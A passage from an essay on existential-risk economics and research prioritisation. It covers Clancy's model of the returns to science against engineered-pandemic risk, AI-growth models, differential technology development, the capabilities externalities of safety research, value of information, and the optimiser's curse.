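A panel that includes people from outside the field should agree on an acceptable limit before anyone calculates the risk. Otherwise the panel can accept whatever number it gets. The limit should cover the whole risk, including the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Suppose the limit is one expected death among eight billion people, and the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Someone then has to defend the claim that, even if the argument is flawed, the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is less than one in eight million.

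## Weighing the benefits of faster science against catastrophic risk

A safety case covers one experiment, but some funders try to improve science as a whole, for example by testing which ways of awarding grants lead to the most discoveries. They can't know in advance what those discoveries will be. If they succeed, people will get new medicines sooner, and perhaps new weapons too.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, weighed these effects against each other. Clancy asked whether stopping all scientific research for one year would leave people better or worse off in the long run. They would lose a year's progress in income and health, but they would also delay by a year the time when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy calls the years after that point a "time of perils",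 using the term only for biological dangers.

### The trade in its simplest form

Suppose a child will be born on the day the danger begins. From then on, everyone has an extra probability *d* of dying each year, and if the child dies young, there will be no grandchild. By stopping science for a year, the parent can spare the child one year of danger. If each life is worth *U*, letting science continue costs 2*dU*, because the extra year puts both lives at risk. Science pays off slowly, so only the grandchild benefits from it, gaining a fraction *x* from higher income and *y* from longer life. The parent should let science continue if

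$$2dU < (x+y)U \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{x+y}{2}$$

To estimate *x*, Clancy values a year of healthy life at 2 plus the natural logarithm of income, measured as a multiple of today's average. A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%, which adds 0.0025 to each year's value of 2, so *x* is 0.125%. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been growing by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of this growth, which makes *y* about 0.26%. The break-even danger is therefore about 0.19% a year. Covid-19 killed roughly 10 million people in 2021, or 0.13% of humanity, so science would be worth having even if it brought a new disease that killed that many people every year.

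### The full model

The full calculation covers everyone alive now and later, and needs more assumptions.

| Quantity | Clancy's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income growth from new technology | 1%, or 0.75% after a year without science | Share of patents that build on scientific papers, and a guess at how inventors would manage without new ones |
| Delay before the average person benefits | 74 years | 20 years from discovery to use in rich countries, 54 more to spread worldwide |
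| Start of the danger | 15 years after 2023 | Inferred from the 2022 forecasting tournament |
| Yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide | 2% | 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for another economic break, 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI |
| Added yearly chance of death during the danger | 0.0021% (superforecasters) or 0.0385% (experts) | The same tournament |

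The 2% works like a discount rate. It favours stopping science because the present era has a 74% chance of lasting until the danger starts, but only a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive.

Clancy had to infer yearly deaths from the experts' answers because the tournament had no question about them. The answers imply that each dangerous year carries a 0.49% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 2% of humanity, a 0.067% chance of one that kills about 20%, and a 0.023% chance of one that kills everybody. Multiplying each chance by its death toll and adding the results gives the average person a 0.046% chance of death. Subtracting the 0.0075% chance that people already face leaves 0.0385%. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and Clancy chose the average death tolls of 2% and 20%.

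The next table shows how much good the average dollar spent on science does, compared with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast | Simpler model | More realistic model of health |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 239 | 48 |
| Added yearly mortality at which the return is zero | 0.15% | 0.13% |

In the simpler model, a year of medical progress permanently raises population growth, and people who would otherwise never have been born count as much as people who would have died early. The more realistic model fixes births at 130 million a year and assumes that further gains in life expectancy get harder. Clancy prefers this model, which produces the report's headline return of about 70.

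At $70 of social value per dollar, average spending on science does about as much good as giving cash to some of the world's poorest people. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth 70 times as much to someone who earns about $700 a year as to someone who earns $50,000. The case for improving science is stronger, as Clancy illustrated with made-up numbers in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If a $1 billion programme made that money go 10% further, it would be like spending another $36 billion on science, which would be worth $2.5 trillion.

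As long as civilisation survives, the benefits of faster science easily outweigh the catastrophic risk. An added mortality of 0.15% a year is equivalent to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity about every 320 years. The experts expect about a quarter of that added mortality, even though their figure is 18 times the superforecasters'. Assuming that the danger starts immediately barely changes the result.

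### When civilisation can end

These returns treat the death of everyone as the loss of eight billion lives, with no effect on humanity's chance of reaching whatever comes after the present era. Clancy then adds the value of that later future, *F*, and the yearly chance of extinction during the danger, *e*. If *B* is the benefit of a year of science and *p* is the 98% chance that the present era lasts another year,

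$$\text{Net gain} = B - e\,\frac{1-p}{1-p(1-e)}\,F$$

The fraction is the chance that humanity would otherwise survive the dangerous years, about 99% according to the experts' forecasts. The experts' answers imply that *e* is 0.0229%, over 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%.

The break-even value of *F* for the experts' forecast and the more realistic model follows from Clancy's figures:

- A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit of welfare. The world spends $357 billion a year on science with a return of 48, so *B* = 48 × 357 billion ÷ 50,000 = 0.34 billion units.
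- Eight billion people with 2 units each enjoy 16 billion units a year, so *B* is 0.0214 years, or about eight days, of the world's present welfare.
- The extra year of danger costs 0.0229% × 0.99 = 0.0226% of *F*.
- The two are equal when *F* = 0.0214 ÷ 0.000226, or about 95 years of present welfare.

This threshold is the "100 years" in Clancy's summary. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than that, funders should not speed up science. With the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth 11 days and the threshold is about 19,000 years. In the simpler model, the threshold is about 470 years with the experts' figures and 91,000 years with the superforecasters'.

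Suppose the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare. If the experts' figures are right, speeding up science loses the equivalent of 83 days of present welfare and gains eight, so it does far more harm than good. The superforecasters' figures imply a net benefit, with a loss of 14 hours and a gain of 11 days.

The threshold of 95 years is slightly too low. Clancy's formula subtracts the loss as though the danger began immediately, but there is a 26% chance that the present era will end before the danger starts. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 130 years, which is still short compared with most people's hopes for humanity.

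### How much is the future worth?

Clancy translates these thresholds into discount rates. If population stays constant, income grows by 1% a year and welfare is discounted at a yearly rate *r*, the future is worth this many years of present welfare:

$$F = \frac{1}{r} + \frac{0.005\,(1-r)}{r^2}$$

| Discount rate | Value of the future, in years | Speed up science on the experts' forecast? | On the superforecasters'? |
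|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.1% | 130 | No | Yes |
| 0.2% | 1,700 | No | Yes |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | No | No |

American government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1% for the most distant benefits, and an earlier Open Philanthropy report used 0.2%. At either rate, the decision depends on which forecasters are right. (At 1.1%, it also depends on the correction for the delayed danger, which makes the choice almost even on the experts' forecast.)

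Clancy's forum summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, started an argument about discounting. One reader objected that a constant rate of even 1% amounts to ignoring distant generations, because it would have justified people 10,000 years ago in accepting the loss of all modern civilisation in return for a slightly better meal. Others replied that nobody then could have foreseen the effects of such a choice, and that a discount rate is a simple way to allow for this ignorance.

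The objection is stronger for extinction than for most other events, because extinction's permanent effect is foreseeable. The chance that something else ends humanity first is a better reason to discount the future, but it leaves the right rate uncertain. Someone who finds rates of 2% and 0.05% equally plausible should average the two results and value the future at about 11,000 years, which is far above the experts' threshold but below the superforecasters'.

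### Would slower science make people safer?

The calculation assumes that stopping science for a year postpones the danger by a year. Clancy thinks it may be too late for a pause to do this, because scientists may already have published everything an attacker needs, and better AI may be enough to make that knowledge usable. A pause would then lose the benefits of science without delaying the danger. In the simpler model, if the danger starts at once and the experts' mortality figure is used, the return on science is 227 if a pause could delay the danger and 305 if it could not.

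In the model, AI is also one of the events that could end the present era, but science does not affect when it arrives or how dangerous it is. Clancy left out the risks from AI because companies develop it largely outside the academic system that the funder hoped to improve. This was a reasonable way to limit the question in 2024, but the separation is weaker now that AI systems do some of the research. If a general improvement in science also brought dangerous AI closer, the losses could easily be larger than the ones Clancy counted. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, raising the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is equivalent to losing 37 days of that welfare, more than three times what a year of science is worth on the superforecasters' figures.

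#### Science that reduces the danger

A programme that improves science might also lead to better vaccines and detection. Faster science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to leave the total risk unchanged. In the model, the present era has a 2% chance of ending each year, so the danger lasts 50 years on average. An extra year of danger therefore raises the total risk by a fiftieth, which a 2% cut in each year's risk would offset.

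Clancy guesses that a year of science would reduce the danger by only 0.26%, the same proportion by which it extends life. On the experts' forecast, this raises the threshold for the value of the future from 95 years to 111. Research aimed directly at pandemic defence could presumably reduce the danger much more than science does on average.

#### Passing through the danger quickly

Another argument for speed is that science may eventually end the danger it creates. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, for example, faster growth can increase the risk for a while but still reduce the total risk, because people can afford proper protection sooner.

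Suppose dangerous capabilities are 15 years of research away at today's pace, and a reliable defence is 40 years away. People would live with the danger for 25 years. If research ran 10% faster throughout, the danger would last 22.7 years, and on the experts' figures the total chance of extinction would fall from 0.57% to 0.52%. But one extra year of progress before the danger begins would bring both dates forward by a year and leave the 25 years between them unchanged. The argument therefore supports a lasting increase in speed, or a burst of research once the danger has arrived. It fails if the defence comes from a source that the funder's programme doesn't affect, such as AI companies, because the danger would then start earlier and end on the same date.

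There is some evidence that research responds to new threats. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large budget increases during the AIDS epidemic and again in the 2000s, when officials feared bioterrorism. About 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The tournament's experts seem to expect the danger to decline. Their answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' figure hardly changes, falling from 0.06% to 0.05%.

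Scientists usually respond after a threat has become obvious, which would be too late if the first attack killed everyone. The first attack seems unlikely to do that even on the experts' forecasts, which imply that about 4% of engineered pandemics would cause extinction. The larger weakness in the argument that faster science brings defences sooner is that a funder can pay for those defences directly, without speeding up the rest of science.

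### Clancy's verdict

Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth, for three reasons:

- Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%.
- Pessimism extended even to natural hazards. The third of participants most worried about AI gave asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events a 0.14% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third.
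- In an earlier study, specialists gave probabilities for biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their ranges added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened.

The third reason is weak, because even if 2.75 independent attacks were the correct expectation, there would be a 24% chance of seeing one or none. The evidence of general pessimism is more persuasive, since knowing about AI is no reason to be more worried about asteroids. But neither group has since proved more accurate overall on the tournament's short-run questions, so 3 in 4 looks a little too confident.

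Clancy thinks that if the experts are right, there is a 50% chance that it is too late for a pause to help, and a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction in the long run. Given a 25% chance that the experts are right, the chance that faster science is not worth the risk is 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%. Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good.

A 6% chance can still outweigh the benefits if the loss is large enough, as Clancy acknowledges. Six per cent of the experts' extinction penalty is about 0.0014% of the future's value. At Clancy's preferred return of 60, a year of science is worth just under ten days of present welfare, so the expected loss exceeds the benefit if the future is worth more than about 1,900 years of present welfare. But Clancy's figures give another 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science *reduces* the danger.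 Whether science should go faster then depends on whether it would reduce the risk in those cases by more than it would raise the risk in the others, and nobody has estimated that.

Clancy declines to combine the probabilities into a final answer because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk through separate programmes, without worrying much about how they interact, except in unusually dangerous fields such as gain-of-function research. Many economists give similar advice on climate change, recommending policies for growth alongside subsidies for clean energy.

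One reader of the forum summary worried that a side effect can sometimes outweigh the original goal, and that AI might be such a case. This is a fair objection, and it limits where the advice applies. The advice suits a funder who improves peer review across all of science, because the effect on any particular weapon is small and indirect, but not someone deciding whether to fund research on a specific virus.

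### Growth against extinction in models of AI

Economists have asked the same question about AI, where both the possible gains and the risks are much larger. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. The economy could then grow about as fast as people can add computers and robots, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, income would rise tenfold in about a decade. Their scenarios range from the best case, in which the AI shares humanity's goals, to bad ones in which it takes control and people die out, immediately or later.

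Growiec and Prettner ask what an imaginary planner acting for all of humanity would do. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if that risk were already low, and might give up AI that carries this risk altogether if the risk could not be brought to zero. The only assumption they find that overturns this result is that welfare can rise without limit as people get richer. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2024 that the gains from enormous wealth can then outweigh the loss from extinction. Even then, Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay a lot for safety.

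#### The curve of the utility function

A simple example shows why the shape of the curve matters. Let *c* be income as a multiple of today's. Clancy's measure of yearly welfare, 2 + ln *c*, grows without limit, though more and more slowly. An alternative is 3 − 1/*c*, which has the same value and slope at today's income but can never exceed 3. Suppose AI will either multiply everyone's income permanently or kill everyone immediately, and that the only alternative is to stay at today's income forever. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is

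$$1 - \frac{u(1)}{u(c)}$$

| Income multiplied by | Welfare without limit (2 + ln *c*) | Welfare with a limit (3 − 1/*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 31% |
| 100 | 70% | 33% |
| 1 million | 87% | 33% |

If welfare can rise without limit as income grows, a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk, but if welfare has an upper limit, no amount of money justifies a risk above one in three. These figures are all alarmingly high, partly because the example values a year of life at only two years' income. If a year of life is worth six years' income, the acceptable risk for a tenfold gain falls to 28% without the limit and 13% with it.

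The same curve affects how much a society should spend on safety as it gets richer. In a 2016 model by Jones, which Clancy summarises, inventors can work on either ordinary products or technology that saves lives. As in Aschenbrenner's model, a society should move researchers into safety as it gets richer, because each year of life becomes worth more to its people. Someone ten times as rich as people are today values a year of life at 4.3 years of their income on the unlimited curve and 29 years on the limited one. The rising share of American research and spending devoted to health fits Jones's prediction, though other explanations are possible. In Jones's model, growth competes with safety for researchers but does no harm by itself, whereas in Aschenbrenner's it can be dangerous.

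#### The rate of discounting

The length of the future made no difference to the table, because extinction and permanent wealth would both affect every later year. It matters enormously if people can wait. Suppose a year's delay would remove some of the risk, and AI would then make everyone ten times richer anyway. Waiting sacrifices only one year of extra income, while hurrying puts the whole future at stake. If the future is worth *N* years after discounting, the most extra risk people should accept to avoid the delay is

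$$\frac{u(10)-u(1)}{N \times u(10)}$$

At a discount rate of 1%, *N* is about 100, and the answer is 0.54% on the unlimited curve and 0.31% on the limited one. At a rate of 0.01%, *N* is about 10,000, and both answers are a hundredth as large. The curve therefore matters most when the choice is now or never. But a government or company can usually postpone a powerful system without giving it up forever, so the more realistic choice is now or later, where the discount rate matters most.

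Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and they think their model understates the problem because it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. The conclusion is plausible, but a planner's willingness to pay a lot for safety doesn't show that extra money would buy much of it. That depends on whether any research would lower the risk and produce results before developers build the dangerous systems.

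## Choosing which research to do first

A funder who wants to spend more on safety still has to choose between projects such as a vaccine, a study of deceptive AI and a campaign for a treaty. The funder needs to know how much risk the extra money would remove in each case, which economists call its marginal effect. This effect may be small even for the most dangerous hazard, because research on it may be making no progress or other people may already be funding all the useful work.

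### Comparing programmes at the margin

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise researchers to compare problems by their importance (how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress), their tractability (how much progress more resources would buy) and their neglectedness (how little work others are doing). A funder should also ask whether someone else would do the work anyway. For a small addition to existing spending, these combine into

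$$\text{Risk removed} = S \times t \times \frac{d}{E} \times (1-a)$$

*S* is the risk that a complete solution would remove, *E* is what the world already spends on the problem, and *d* is the extra money. The factor *t* measures tractability. If *t* is 0.1, a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. The factor *a* is the chance that another funder would pay for the same work.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and *t* is 0.1 for both of these invented programmes.

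| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a complete solution would remove | 2 percentage points | 0.2 points |
| Existing spending | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| Risk removed, if nobody else would pay | 0.0002 points | 0.001 points |
| Chance that somebody else would pay | 0% | 90% |
| Risk removed after allowing for this | 0.0002 points | 0.0001 points |

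Programme B addresses a problem a tenth the size, but money goes five times as far there because so few people work on it. Programme A ranks higher in the end because another funder would probably pay for B anyway. The last row slightly understates the value of funding B, since a grant would free the other funder's million for something else. If the other funder would have paid three years later, the grant would still bring protection three years earlier.

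*Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open questions from the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that neglectedness changes over time. A field that nobody funds today may be crowded in five years, and some opportunities close. Another question on the list is how far companies will solve safety problems by themselves, simply to make AI more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to consider whether a future AI could do their work much better than people can, in which case their results might soon be obsolete.

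Many comparisons use scores instead of quantities. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave 12 research problems one to three dots on each of their criteria. Making AI honest got three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Transparency, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, also got three for importance but only one for each of the other two. Multiplying the dots gives honesty 18 and transparency 3, but the sixfold ratio isn't meaningful, because three dots don't represent three times as much as one. In the table above, existing spending alone differs by a factor of 50. Scores like these help a funder draw up a shortlist. Hendrycks and Mazeika offered theirs only as a rough sketch that would change.

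### Differential technology development

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people will eventually invent all of them. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, a funder who refuses to support a dangerous invention can delay it but not prevent it. Bostrom argued that the timing still matters, as do who develops the technology and in what circumstances, and that funders can influence all three (quoted in the online guide *differential technology development*).

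Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, present it as a way to manage a whole portfolio of technologies, since one invention can change the danger of another. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development* (Sandberg):

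- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. For example, coded locks make it harder to set off a nuclear weapon without permission.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm, as vaccines do for engineered viruses.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

In the earlier example of a 25-year gap between a danger and its defence, making all research 10% faster cut the chance of extinction from 0.57% to 0.52%. Bringing only the defence forward by five years would instead cut it to 0.46%.

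Encryption is a good real example. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts, medical records and state secrets. Researchers can design codes that would withstand such a machine before anyone builds it, and Sandberg describes the US National Security Agency, Google and others racing to get these codes into use first. Starting early is especially valuable because a spy can copy an encrypted message today and read it years later. Unlike many safety projects, designing better codes does not help anyone build the technology it protects against.

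The approach requires people to predict which technologies will be dangerous and to speed up or delay their arrival. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the published version of the paper, concludes that both are sometimes possible. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines the technology. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. But in the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

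Sustained support can make a protective technology arrive sooner, as it did with solar power. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Governments helped bring the price down by paying for early panels when they were still expensive.

Speeding up protective research is also easier to arrange than stopping dangerous research, because it doesn't require funders to agree. Suppose ten funders independently consider a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Bostrom, Sandberg and a co-author call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps a good project. If each of the ten has only a 30% chance of recognising its merit, the chance that at least one funds it is still 97%.

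### Can anyone separate useful research from harmful research?

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that fields of science are so intertwined that in the long run people could suppress the dangerous parts only by giving up technological progress altogether. He also thought useful and harmful techniques were too close for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", a phrase Clancy quotes. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, and each time the barrier lasted perhaps five years. Von Neumann expected a division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within a decade.

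A few years' lead is valuable to an army, but von Neumann thought that protecting civilisation would require permanently separating harmful technology from useful technology. Any country that broke a ban would gain an advantage, so someone would have to enforce it everywhere. A world authority able to do that could exist only if countries had already settled their disputes. He thought the best remaining hope was a long series of small, sensible decisions.

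Clancy replies that if AI is about to transform society, several years of separation could be very valuable. I think this is right if something useful happens in those years. If a reliable defence is ten years away, delaying the danger by five years halves the time people spend exposed to it. The same delay only postpones the danger if no defence is coming, in which case people alive now would still benefit, but humanity's long-run prospects would hardly improve.

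Von Neumann's argument is also mainly about prohibition, and the history of bans partly supports it. Sandberg finds that none of the bans examined worked completely, and that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when many people want it, and when many parties have to cooperate. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but code was too easy to copy. Bans do better when the equipment is large and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body makes the decisions. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans have held largely because demand is so low. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army had yet used in battle.

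Von Neumann predicted that control of the global climate would create dangers worse than nuclear war, and that countries would certainly exploit it once it became possible. This has not happened so far. In 1977 a treaty prohibited hostile uses of weather modification with widespread, lasting or severe effects, and no army has a useful weather weapon today. The lack of such weapons is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the technology was unreliable to begin with.

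Von Neumann's objection is strongest when the same discovery brings both the benefit and the danger. A better method for designing viruses could lead to gene therapies or weapons, and no funder can pay for only the therapies. The objection is weakest for protective work with one direct use, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or cleaning indoor air. Sandberg accepts that the strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is the most important example, and even research meant to make it safe may make it more powerful.

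### Does AI safety research speed up dangerous AI?

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for the side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable in general. Suppose a team wants an AI system to recognise unusual inputs, so that it can stop and alert a person. The team could improve this skill alone, or it could train a model that does everything more accurately, including this. Both approaches raise the safety score. With the second, however, other developers would have got the same improvement from ordinary progress, and the more capable model might be dangerous in new ways.

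Their questionnaire for researchers includes these questions:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, following instructions or AI that improves itself?
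- Among humans, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does the safety benefit come along with, or as a result of, progress in other capabilities?

A "yes" to any of the last four questions is evidence against the project but doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure both effects. A team working on image recognition, for example, should report how much its method improves the safety score and how much it improves accuracy on a standard set of pictures.

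Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for several published papers. One was about adversarial training, in which a model practises on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train, so it clearly favours safety. They noted, though, that other researchers had used a version of the method to improve language models. Another paper, which they co-wrote, introduced 25 text adventure games that test whether an AI behaves morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had made a widely used software library generate text faster, which helps everyone who builds language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged the harm small because similar tools already existed.

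The questions would have been useful for judging reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Researchers often presented this as a way to teach AI human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that it would also make models more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with this method, and the race between AI companies sped up.

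Some researchers object that they must build advanced systems to study the dangers of such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require this, and that safety researchers can use whatever systems others build. That is a good answer for a university group with a small budget, but it is less convincing for dangers that appear only in the most capable models, which companies may not share with outsiders.

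The questionnaire has two other weaknesses. Researchers fill it in for their own work, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Safety research can also speed up AI in ways that test scores don't measure. If a method leaves a model's abilities unchanged but makes it less likely to embarrass the company that owns it, the company may release it sooner. For example, a safety technique might cut the chance of losing control of a powerful system from 10% to 9%, but also bring the system's release forward by a year. If other researchers would have used that year to cut the risk by two percentage points, the risk would have been 8% without the technique, lower than the 9% with it.

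### The value of finding out first

Sometimes the best first step is to learn more. The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if someone answers a question before making it:

$$VOI = E\left[\max_a v(a)\right] - \max_a E\left[v(a)\right]$$

The first term is the expected value when the decision-maker learns the truth and then picks the best act *a*. The second is the value of the act that looks best without that knowledge.

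In the opening example, an experiment had a 98% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, so the laboratory should refuse to run it and get 0. Now suppose a free and perfect test shows whether the experiment is dangerous. There is a 98% chance that the test finds it safe and the laboratory gains 10, and a 2% chance that the laboratory refuses and gets 0. The decision is now worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 instead of 0, so the laboratory should be willing to pay up to 9.8 for such a test, which is almost the experiment's whole benefit.

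The physicist who put the chance of harm at 0.5% would have run the experiment without a test, for an expected value of 4.95. With a test, the expected value is 9.95, so the test is worth 5. People who disagree about whether to run an experiment can therefore agree to run a test first.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one misses a fraction *m* of dangerous experiments, the value of testing and then trusting the result is

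$$9.8 - 0.02 \times m \times 1{,}000 = 9.8 - 20m$$

A test that catches 90% of dangerous experiments is worth 7.8, but one that catches only half is worth nothing, because the laboratory should still refuse after a reassuring result. False alarms matter less. If the first test also stops a fifth of safe experiments, its value falls to about 5.8. But if the possible loss is a million instead of 1,000, a test is worthless unless it misses fewer than about 1 in 2,000 dangerous experiments. Few tests are that reliable, which is a serious problem for research that might cause extinction.

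A study has no value for a decision if none of its possible results would change that decision. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk, a study that might move a government's estimate from 5% to 15% won't help it decide whether to take the precaution. Some tests would also be dangerous, such as making a mirror bacterium to see how it behaves. Among safe studies that could change a decision, the cheap and informative ones should usually come first, as Kent advised in the Brookhaven case.

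### Why the most promising option usually disappoints

A funder who compares many programmes and picks the one with the highest estimated value will probably get less value than expected. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the ones that are too high are more likely to rank first. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It occurs even if every estimate is honest and unbiased.

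Suppose ten programmes are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will average about 3.1. With 100 programmes, it will average about 5. Comparing more programmes makes the top one look better, even though all of them are still worth 0.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder believed about such programmes before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the prior has a mean of 0, the corrected estimate is

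$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{noise variance}} \times \text{estimate}$$

The prior variance measures how much programmes really differ, and the noise variance measures how unreliable the estimates are. Suppose the prior variance is 1. A programme with an estimate of 4 and a noise variance of 4 has a corrected value of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. A second programme with an estimate of 2 and a noise variance of 1 has a corrected value of 2 × 1/2 = 1. The funder should choose the second programme, even though its original estimate was half as high.

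This correction tends to favour programmes with a track record over speculative ones. It can go too far if a few programmes are vastly better than the rest, as many funders of existential risk work believe. In that case, the bell curve is the wrong prior and a very high estimate should shrink less. Choosing the prior is also difficult because nobody knows how much past projects reduced the risk of extinction. Even so, a funder who makes no correction treats the estimates as free of error.

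### Kent's case for testing quantum theory

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) makes an expected-value argument for searching much more widely for failures of quantum theory, which few people would associate with existential risk. The theory has passed every test so far, but physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement and have no satisfactory quantum theory of gravity. Some deeper theories that could replace it would allow much more powerful computers. In the extreme case, a computer could solve a very hard puzzle almost as easily as it could check the answer. Kent thinks that is unlikely, because it would require unlimited precision, but considers a smaller advance plausible.

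Humans may have only about 30 years left to direct physics before AI takes over. Kent therefore argues that only discoveries that affect AI could make a long-term difference to our welfare. If a discovery that transforms computing is possible, we should want humans to make it while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards. The probability *p* of such a discovery may be small, but its impact *I* would be very large, so the expected impact *pI* could still be large.

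Kent gives these credences, with the impact of each in words:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Impact if true |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that steer the universe along certain paths | 25% | Revolution in quantum theory and cosmology |
| Gravity is not quantum | 25% | Revolution in fundamental physics |
| Measurements that quantum theory does not allow | 10% | Revolution in quantum theory |
| These give much more powerful computing in theory | 4% | Possible technological revolution |
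| They do so in the medium term | 1% | Technological and AI revolution |
| New laws connected with consciousness | 20% | Revolution in understanding mind and matter |
| These give much more powerful computing in theory | 12% | Possible technological and AI revolution |
| They do so in the medium term | 1% | Technological and AI revolution |

Only the two 1% figures bear directly on the argument about AI. If the two hypotheses are independent, the chance that at least one is true is about 2%. Kent admits that many readers will find the credences high. The physicist Renato Renner has bet Kent 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond the standard theory of measurement by 2040. Kent profits on average if the chance that it will is above 1 in 101, so taking the bet shows only that Kent puts that chance above about 1%.

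Kent recognises that this sort of reasoning can justify almost anything, the problem known as Pascal's mugging. Before anyone relies on *pI*, Kent wants a lower bound for *p*, an upper bound for *I* and a survey of other hypotheses whose *pI* is as high or higher. For quantum theory, Kent asks:

- How likely is it that an alternative to quantum theory is right?
- Would it give major advantages for computing and machine learning in principle?
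- Could people realistically exploit them within 30 years?
- Will anyone find the theory within 50 years?
- Is a more human-friendly future intelligence significantly more likely if humans make the discovery and exploit it?
- After careful answers to all of these, does the idea still rank high among the known and hypothetical existential risks?

Kent says he has no definitive answers to these questions, and his argument is weakest on the last one. He points out that even credences a thousand times lower would leave *pI* very large. But nobody can calculate *pI*, because *I* has no numerical value, and many other speculative ideas would pass the same test. To decide what to fund, we need to know whether *pI* is larger than it is for the alternatives. In the only comparison he offers, Kent mistakenly cites Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change as 1% each, when Ord's table gives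 1 in 1,000.

It is also doubtful that the research would change the outcome. The probability that nature permits better computers is not the probability that a grant leads humans to find them first. Suppose nature permits them with a probability of 2%, a programme raises the chance that humans get there before AI by five percentage points, and getting there first lowers the risk of extinction by one point. The programme then lowers the risk by

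$$0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

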